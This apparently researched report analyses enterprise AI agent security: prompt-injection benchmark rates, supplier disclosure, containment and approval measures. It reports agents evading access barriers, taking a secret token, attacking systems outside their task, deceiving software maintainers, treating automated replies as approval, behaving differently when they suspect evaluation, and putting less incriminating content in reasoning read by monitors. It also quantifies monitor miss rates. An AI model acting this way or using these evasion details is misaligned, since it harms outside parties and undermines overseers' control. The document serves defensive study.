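In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Zenity, 43% of respondents named HIPAA among the frameworks that most shape agent governance, 37% named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and 34% named SOC 2 or ISO 27001. HIPAA, a 1996 American law that protects health information, requires organizations it covers to limit and record access to patients' data. Those requirements are useful when an agent reads the data, but complying with them doesn't show whether planted text can hijack the agent. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify companies against it.

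It is odd that HIPAA, a health law, came first among IT and security professionals in general. Many of them may handle health data, or a law that carries fines may get more attention than guidance that doesn't. The survey asked what influences governance, so it doesn't show that these companies rely on HIPAA instead of testing their agents. But only 31% had formally adopted a policy on agents, and 13% felt highly prepared for coming AI regulation.

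The AIUC-1 briefing described earlier criticises NIST's framework and ISO 42001 for omitting specific technical controls. Help Net Security lists three examples: checking the details of an agent's requests to its tools, logging prompt injection, and testing whether containment works when several agents interact. A company could have a sound risk committee and still lack these useful controls. The consortium behind the briefing has an interest in this criticism because it promotes a certificate that covers technical controls.

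### What suppliers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four products had a system card for the agent itself, rather than for the model it runs on.

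Products documented compliance standards much more often than test results, and only five listed no standards. The 13 products for automating business work disclosed the least, with information missing from 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. A CISO choosing such a product is therefore more likely to find a certificate than a test result.

The index measures disclosure, and a supplier may test its agent thoroughly without publishing anything, or share results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The index is good evidence that buyers can't compare most products from public information, but it doesn't show that suppliers that don't publish test results have less safe agents.

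One of the index's case studies covers HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates. HubSpot has compliance certifications and hired an outside firm to try to break into the product, but the index reports no published method or results for that test. Breeze asks for approval of actions by default, although agents that start automatically can run without it. Neither HubSpot nor its customers can vouch for the whole agent, because HubSpot can't anticipate every use and customers can't inspect the model.

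In the index, Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a running agent in four products, including Breeze. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A certificate could be accurate without covering these limits, so a customer might discover them only during an incident.

### Prompt-injection scores

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, runs a prompt-injection benchmark. Single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to the system card passage in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an 8.5% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, using 1,810 selected attacks.

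These figures probably aren't directly comparable, because the two cards report different attack success rates for the same model, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card reports 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's reports 27.0%. The attacks or the model's settings presumably differed. Using Sol as a rough baseline, attacks succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Sol, and about a third as often against Astra as against Sol. Opus 5 therefore still seems about three times as resistant as Astra.

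A low rate per attempt can become a high one over many attempts. If attempts were independent, Opus 5's rate of 0.2% would rise to 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000, according to the formula used earlier for repeated actions (here $1 - 0.998^n$). The published results for several versions of Claude Opus, shown in the table, don't follow this formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures are from a different test and come from VentureBeat.

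| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported chance of a success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an agent resists the first ten attempts in a scenario, that scenario is probably hard to attack, so the eleventh attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was.

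If attackers could never succeed in 96.7% of scenarios, but each attempt worked 6% of the time in the other 3.3%, the results would match both of Opus 5's published figures, 0.2% and 2.0%. After 1,000 attempts in one randomly chosen scenario, the chance of a success would be 3.3%, rather than the 86% the formula gave. But an attacker who didn't need to target a particular company could make one attempt in each of 1,000 unrelated scenarios and have about an 86% chance of at least one success. The same score can therefore be much less reassuring for all of a vendor's customers together than for a single company.

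Real attempts may also depend on each other, because an attacker who sees why one message failed can improve the next, and a message that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others. Gray Swan's attacks are curated, so they may be more effective than those most companies receive. A determined attacker who studies one company's agent could do better still.

An agent's setting can affect its security more than its model does. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, the attackers' chance of success reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A later VentureBeat article reports that 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded without safeguards, and 0.5% with them. Those safeguards are part of Anthropic's own product, so a company that builds a browser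 agent on the same model without equivalent protection should expect a rate closer to 31.5%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the scenarios a company faces, up to 2.3% of the company's scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. A company's actual scenarios will differ from Anthropic's test scenarios.

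### How often Astra exceeded its task without an attacker

OpenAI also tested what Astra does in simulated workplace applications when the instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated. It designed the tasks to be difficult, though each had a safe solution. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised transaction, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When OpenAI added its standard instructions on when to ask the user first, Astra's rate fell to 3.0% and Sol's to 8.0%. Astra's data leak rate, however, was 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them.

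Another test began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as being denied access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI describes most of these situations as low-stakes and ran the test without safeguards that might have stopped the agents. Astra is much improved, but its 19% rate should still concern any company whose agents can find stray credentials, because the PocketOS deletion also began when an agent met an obstacle and looked for another route.

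OpenAI's most realistic test used 54,218 tasks that its own staff had previously given to coding agents. Each model took over at the last turn of the conversation, and another model simulated the tools' output. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts as seriously misaligned and 34 of Astra's, or about one in 1,600 for Astra. Because these counts are small, the true reduction from Sol to Astra could plausibly be from 30% to 69%. In one flagged case, the user wanted help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages.

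Part of the improvement may come from a change in what the monitor could detect. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. OpenAI thinks highly destructive behavior would usually be visible from the actions alone. That is reasonable for an action like deleting a database, but less so for reading files the agent doesn't need.

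### The UK AI Security Institute's simulation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would attack outsiders without being asked. It gave the model a difficult security exercise that appeared to allow internet access by accident. Other models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk, and AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's card gives a different figure from AISI's evaluation, 60 of 499 runs (12%), and neither account explains the difference.

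The card also shows how much the instructions matter. The 60 runs came from a version that didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked in two of 500 runs, a thirtyfold drop. "Despite being told not to" therefore describes those two runs better than the 29.2%. Stating the scope clearly seems to be an easy and effective precaution, though two failures in 500 would be too many for an agent that could attack someone else's systems.

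Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The same could happen at a company that sets up automatic replies to keep its agents from getting stuck.

Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that the targets were fake, the 29.2% would greatly overstate the danger to real ones. But AISI observed that models in earlier incidents had called parts of a real environment simulated before going out of bounds, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers real systems little protection.

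### 122 runs on the live internet

In an earlier test, in July, AISI ran seven models through two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs, and deliberately gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people in an effort to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

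By these counts, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left online, and most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The actions are therefore much weaker evidence of a general rate than 19 separate incidents would be.

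OpenAI (2026) reports that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this fully explains the misbehavior, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

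The activity took place between 25 and 28 July and may have gone undetected for as long as three days. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of the 28th and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and other developers' test incidents was that "they weren't being monitored". AISI's general monitoring did catch the activity, but the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

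### A hardened network without defenders

AISI has also measured how much damage a model could do if directed to attack. Its hardest simulated company network had strong access controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The median run took Astra 42.6 hours. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

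The test measured the models' ability, since AISI had told them to break in. AISI had also disabled their safeguards, and a mistake in the network gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. No security team was watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. A company that could recognise and contain an intruder within a working day might have interrupted the median run. Whether it did would depend on how many usable signs the models left for defenders, which success rates don't measure.

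### From a test rate to a company's own rate

A controlled test can prove that a behaviour occurs, as AISI's simulation did when Astra attacked outside its task. A test can also compare models, but only on the tasks it contains. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's workplace tests and much worse in AISI's simulation, so a CISO would reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer depending on which results they used.

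To estimate how often a behaviour would happen at a company, one would need at least three quantities. If $f$ is the share of the company's tasks that resemble the test, $b$ the rate of misbehaviour in the test, and $s$ the share of bad attempts that safeguards stop, the rate per task is roughly

$$f \times b \times (1 - s)$$

AISI's simulation gives only $b$, which is 29.2%. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a year and its safeguards stop 99% of bad attempts. If one task in 1,000 resembles the simulation, the company can expect about three completed attacks a year. If only one in 100,000 does, it can expect one every 34 years. Few companies know $f$ or $s$ to within a factor of ten.

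A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, tested Astra for three days and found that the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

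A company can get a better estimate of its agent's failure rate by testing the agent on copies of its own tasks, with the same tools, permissions and safeguards it uses in practice. About 300 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day could still fail nearly ten times daily at that rate. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The result would hold only until the company changed the model, the instructions or the tools.

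### What certificates are good for

Certificates show that an auditor has checked basic controls, such as whether a supplier removes old accounts, keeps logs and has staff to answer alerts. These controls determine how long an incident lasts. The token at PocketOS and the stolen credentials at Salesloft were the kind of ordinary access problems that such audits look for. A certificate also identifies who is responsible for a control, which gives a customer something to enforce if the supplier neglects it.

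Sanmi Koyejo, whose Stanford lab contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, defends certificates that are more technical by comparing them to multi-factor login. Koyejo says multi-factor login was a specific control that auditors could check, and it reduced breaches in ways that general policies had not. The comparison favours certificates that test a particular safeguard over those that confirm a committee exists. Koyejo also told Help Net Security that early adopters of technical standards get through procurement faster, which suppliers would value even if their agents were no safer.

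Koyejo says the field still lacks long-term comparisons, so claims that certificates do or don't prevent incidents remain unproven. OpenAI's belief that its commercial safeguards would have caught the Hugging Face attack is also unproven and rests on the company's own tests. Surveys show that executives are confident in their controls, but the surveys didn't check those controls.

The gap between security assurances and test results is well documented in a few places. SOC 2 and ISO audits don't test an agent's behaviour, and most suppliers don't publish tests that do. Test results for the same model can also range from no attacks succeeding to a large majority succeeding, depending on the setting and safeguards.

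Outside testers have found serious flaws in a released product as well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought the product's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. ChatGPT Agent was one of the four products in the index with their own system cards.

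## Measures that limit an agent's reach or shorten detection

A company can do little about its suppliers' tests, but it decides what its own agents can reach and how quickly someone can stop them. In the damage model, a measure can reduce the maximum harm, slow it down, keep an action reversible for longer or shorten the exposure window. Most measures do only one or two of these, and all have drawbacks.

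### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege limits what a misbehaving agent can expose even if nobody notices a problem, because the agent can't leak credentials it never received. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes a test in which the identity company Okta asked an agent to complete a form for a fictitious business. The agent entered its whole store of passwords, keys and tokens into a visible field, although nobody had requested them. One test is weak evidence of how often this happens, and Okta has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access controls.

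The main drawback of restricting an agent is that it can disrupt useful work. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz describes, most agreed that limiting an AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, and it ranked last. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks companies avoid disrupting a useful agent and plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." A company could set a date for this in advance by giving a new agent permissions that expire after a month, then renewing only those it used. Some rarely used permissions would turn out to be necessary, and the agent would fail until somebody restored them.

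Limiting an agent's tools matters as much as limiting its access to data. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* gives the example of an HR agent that summarises CVs but has a general-purpose scripting tool, which it could use to send the CVs anywhere. If the agent only needs to read and summarise, it can do its job without the tool.

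Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent's access lasts. Michael Scott, CISO of the data-security company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that an agent's permissions should disappear when its work is done. At 163 actions an hour, a ten-minute token allows about 27 actions. This limit applies mainly to a thief who copies the token. If the scaffolding renews tokens automatically, a hijacked agent will get another, so renewal should depend on a new, legitimate task. Expiry also causes outages when a job outlasts its token.

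Separating test systems from production limits a development agent's reach to whatever the test copy contains. The Replit and PocketOS deletions happened where this separation was missing or incomplete. The measure requires the company to maintain a second system with realistic data. If the company fills that system with real customer records, an agent can still leak them.

A spending cap directly lowers the maximum harm an agent can do, while a rate limit slows the harm. Rate limits help less when detection depends on how many actions a monitor has seen. If the monitor needs 230 actions to raise an alarm, halving the agent's pace doubles the time to the alarm but doesn't change the damage done by then. The slower pace does halve the harm done between the alarm and someone reading it. Both limits will sometimes block legitimate work on busy days.

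Companies can also nest these limits. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe starting with a sandbox for the agent's process, then adding limits on files, network access, request rates and spending. If one layer fails, the next may still hold. They give no measurements for this design, and they acknowledge that tighter containment makes an agent less capable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because staff must configure each new capability and anything that needs outside access breaks the isolation. OpenAI's test agents got out through a package server that was there to provide such access.

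### Keeping actions reversible

Delayed deletion gives a company time to reverse a deletion, as Railway's 48-hour delay would have done for PocketOS. The retained data takes up storage, and the company must still eventually erase personal data when the law requires it. Backups also allow recovery if the agent's credentials don't give access to them, though the company loses whatever changed since the last copy, which is up to a day's work with nightly backups. Neither measure helps if an agent discloses data such as a customer list, because the company can't take it back.

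Running a command in a sandbox first can also prevent an irreversible mistake. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system called CAPER, which does this and reports the consequences to an automatic approver. In one case, the user asked for a routine database update that would also have deleted three tables. The instruction looked harmless, and Claude Code's own automatic check allowed it, but CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. CAPER blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part it needed.

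Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds and cost about two cents a task, nearly the same as approval without the preview. The database example shows how a preview can help, but not how often. A sandbox also can't show what happens after an email reaches a customer or a refund reaches a bank.

### What people and automatic checks catch

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a program allows it. It is a form of inline prevention, so it can stop even a single irreversible action. The gate becomes less effective as people get used to approving requests.

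Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier post reported 93%). A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

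Anthropic's automatic check, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring human approval as well would have stopped only six more, which the testers caught and the check missed, and would have interrupted people all day.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer would probably take more care over a live customer database. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits when it runs without interruption. Even allowing for these concerns, the difference is so large that routine approval prompts don't look like a strong safeguard. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests that people pay more attention when asked about fewer, larger decisions, though some rejections may be a matter of taste.

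The automatic check's error rate depends heavily on what it has to judge.

| Test of Anthropic's automatic check | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|
| Commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's deliberately difficult attacks, after improvements | 7% |

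The 17% miss rate is probably the most relevant to overreach, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Its faster first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

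Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row. If each dangerous attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, independently of the others, an agent that keeps trying has a 43% chance of succeeding before it is stopped.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with a far worse result, an 81% miss rate in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits within a project, which Claude Code allows without running the check. The account is second-hand and the scenarios aren't typical, but the test shows that a low miss rate is little guide to the risk from actions the check doesn't cover.

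Automatic checks also help against hijacking. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0% of attempts when OpenAI's Codex ran with full access, and in 5.8% with its automatic reviewer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

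An action may take effect even when a supervisor correctly rejects it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five had a gate that requires approval before an action. In all five, another action running at the same time as the one under review could take effect while the agent was supposedly paused. A supervisor might reject a refund that had already gone out. The fault didn't appear when models worked on ordinary customer-service tasks, because they made changes one at a time, so it may be rare in practice. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action has to pass, which added about a millisecond to each change.

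### Finding agents and tracing what they did

An inventory of agents shortens detection only indirectly, by letting a company monitor each agent and know whom to contact about it. The Hacker News' *Seeing AI Agents Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a list with no means of enforcement "creates a dangerous kind of confidence". The list is also hard to keep current because an employee can create an agent in minutes.

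Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. In November 2026, they tested it on 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, running each five times on one workstation. The synthetic agents reproduced the connections and commands of real ones but never used a model.

Three of the harmless workloads behaved identically to the agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Simple rules based on behaviour flagged all three, along with an ordinary software installation. Canale and Soulis's detector also checks which service a program connects to. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and found each of the 12 agents in most runs, though it found two of them in only three of the five runs.

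These results overstate how well the detector works, because Canale and Soulis changed two of its rules after seeing how earlier versions did on the same test. The test also included only nine harmless workloads. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such workloads would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the nine.

Timing was a more serious limitation. Scans at random moments detected an agent that worked in short bursts 15 times out of 40. At that rate, a detector that scans hourly has about a 98% chance of finding the agent in a day if it works throughout an eight-hour day. An agent that works for one hour a day would take nearly three working days to find on average. Both estimates assume that the scans are independent and that the AI provider has its own network addresses. When a provider shares its addresses with other services, the detector can recognise a long-lived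 connection only for its first few minutes. The detector also missed agents that ran for a few seconds or inside a virtual machine.

Each scan takes only 154 milliseconds. The detector alerts the user to an unapproved agent but doesn't block it, so the agent's exposure window lasts until somebody acts.

Records that tie every action to an agent and its owner shorten the time between an alert and containment. In the retailer's incident, the analyst had to find out which agent had made the queries and which credential to revoke. SC Media's *Loss of control* reports that 21% of the companies in Okta's survey of CISOs relied on shared credentials or broad service accounts for agents, which makes both harder to determine. Nandakumara suggests that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for what it does, while the CISO controls its access and how quickly staff can stop it. Keeping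 such records requires a separate identity for each agent, storage for the logs and work to join them. No controlled study seems to have measured how much time the records save.

Behavioural alerts and AI-assisted triage speed up detection if they make the evidence clearer or get it to a person sooner. A more sensitive alert can slow it down, as the base-rate example showed. Triage by a language model helped Hugging Face find its intruders, but the model is another system that needs access to the logs, and text planted in them may mislead it.

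An attempt to exceed narrow permissions can be a better alert than unusual behaviour. If an agent may issue refunds through only one payment account, an attempt to use another is suspicious whatever the agent normally does. The company loses this signal if it gives the agent access to both accounts.

### Stopping more than the process

If staff shut down the program that runs an agent, it can't make new decisions, but its earlier ones may still have effects. A job it scheduled will still run, a copied token will still open the customer database, and other agents may act on a false instruction it left in a shared file. Responders therefore have to revoke the tokens and the keys that can issue new ones, remove scheduled jobs, hold queued actions and find out which agents read the suspect material.

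Stopping an agent may not stop actions already under way. In each of the six frameworks Khan tested, at least one kind of cancelled action still took effect after the framework reported the cancellation. A "stopped" status on a dashboard is therefore weak evidence of containment, and staff should check the payment system or database itself.

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested a way to contain a group of agents without stopping all of them. Their system, Airlock, records what each agent reads. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces which agents used it, directly or through others, and blocks the actions that could follow. Most of the harm usually comes after the alert. In the team's smart-home and workflow tests, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions by then, so cancelling queued actions would have prevented almost none of them.

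Airlock has two modes. Full quarantine pauses every affected agent. The "optimised cut" looks for the least disruptive set of permissions and connections to block. For example, an agent that can no longer switch on a lamp may still answer questions. Zhan and colleagues compared both modes with the built-in controls of A2A, a Google protocol that connects agents, and LangGraph, a framework for building them.

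| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Healthy work at risk that survived without repetition (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

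Zhan and colleagues compared matching runs of Airlock's two modes, quarantine and the optimised cut, and found a small and uncertain difference. The difference was large when faulty agents spread the problem aggressively, as quarantine preserved 54% of the work and the optimised cut preserved all of it. In a physical smart home run by real language models, neither mode allowed a wrong protected action after the alert. Quarantine stopped the household's assistant from answering, while the optimised cut let it answer five of six questions correctly.

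A stop command has to arrive before the action it is meant to prevent. At the busiest site, one command in 100 took about 2.3 seconds or longer to deliver and confirm. Such a command would be too late to stop a door from unlocking one second after the alert. In the smart-home service, the next preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after a late alert, which left enough time to stop it.

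When Zhan and colleagues then added four seconds of delay, a version of Airlock that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs. The full version, which relies only on blocks predicted to arrive in time, let none through. An agent taking 163 actions an hour completes only about a tenth of an action in 2.3 seconds, so most companies would gain far more by shortening the 85 minutes an alert spends in a queue.

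The experiment provides good evidence about containment but little about detection, because Zhan and colleagues mostly supplied correct alerts themselves. Airlock assumes that every action passes through its controls and that agents don't adapt to evade them. It can't erase information an agent has already taken in. After a late alert in the smart-home service, the assistant gave no correct answers in any of the runs.

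The central coordinator in Airlock's prototype began to fall behind with more than about ten agents. In a stress test with 63 agents, agents took harmful actions after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. On realistic workflows, total running time with Airlock stayed within 8.5% of that with A2A.

### Prevention first or detection first

Those who put prevention first argue that monitoring an agent with dangerous access means relying on luck every time it acts. SC Media makes this point about guardrails, which have to work correctly on every request once an agent holds a credential. A narrow permission doesn't depend on case-by-case decisions, and it works against new attacks and at night, when nobody reads alerts. Detection comes too late to prevent instant harm like the PocketOS deletion.

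One argument for runtime detection is that a company often can't know in advance what an agent will need. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) criticises "static controls governing dynamic systems" because such controls can't stop a scope violation that an agent's permissions allow, such as the three £40 refunds in the earlier example. Tightening permissions enough to prevent those refunds could leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Permissions also can't restrain a shadow agent that nobody has found.

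Part of the disagreement is over the term "runtime" security, which covers both alerts after an action and checks just before it. Much of what the Cloud Security Alliance recommends under that name is inline prevention, and it also recommends least privilege. The remaining disagreement depends on whether someone can list in advance what the agent needs. That is fairly easy for a refund agent but much harder for a coding agent, whose next task may require a tool nobody thought of.

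There is a stronger case for putting prevention before detection than the reverse. Prevention protects a company even if detection fails, is the only protection against immediate irreversible harm, and makes alerts clearer. But a company that relied on prevention alone would miss misuse of the access it had to leave its agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* combines the two approaches, recommending isolated environments even when the automatic check is on.

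### A refund agent with and without limits

Suppose the retailer's hijacked support agent issues a wrong refund every two minutes. Its payment key allows refunds of up to £500, so the retailer can lose at most £250 a minute. As in the earlier incident, the alert comes after 18 minutes, recognition after 103 and containment after 143. All the figures are invented.

| Change in response | Exposure window | Maximum loss with refunds up to £500 | With refunds up to £50 | With refunds up to £50 and £1,000 a day in total |
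|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 143 minutes | £35,750 | £3,575 | £1,000 |
| Alert comes 15 minutes sooner | 128 minutes | £32,000 | £3,200 | £1,000 |
| Staff cut the agent off in 5 minutes instead of 40 | 108 minutes | £27,000 | £2,700 | £1,000 |
| Alert automatically suspends the agent | 18 minutes | £4,500 | £450 | £450 |

The £50 cap cuts the maximum loss by 90% without any change in monitoring. Sending the alert 15 minutes sooner cuts it by only about 10%, because nobody reads the alert for another 85 minutes. Automatic suspension cuts it by 87% by eliminating that delay and the 40 minutes after it. With the daily limit in place, the agent reaches it after 40 minutes, so only automatic suspension reduces the loss further.

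How much these measures disrupt the retailer depends on its ordinary business. If the agent normally issues 20 refunds a day worth £600 in total, and three of them exceed £50, a supervisor has three requests a day to approve, few enough to read properly. The daily limit allows for some extra refunds, but a faulty batch of kettles could exhaust it by lunchtime and leave customers waiting. With automatic suspension, every false alert would interrupt support.

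The retailer could also hold all refunds until six in the evening. Staff would then have time to cancel every wrong payment in the table, if they knew which ones were wrong. Customers would wait a few hours longer for their money.

None of these limits would stop a more patient attacker. An agent that issues two wrong refunds of £50 a day stays below every cap and probably never triggers an alert based on speed. After 60 days it has cost the retailer £6,000, more than the fast attack could take under the £50 cap. A weekly comparison of refunds with returned goods would limit the loss to about £700 if someone investigated the mismatches and stopped the agent the same day.
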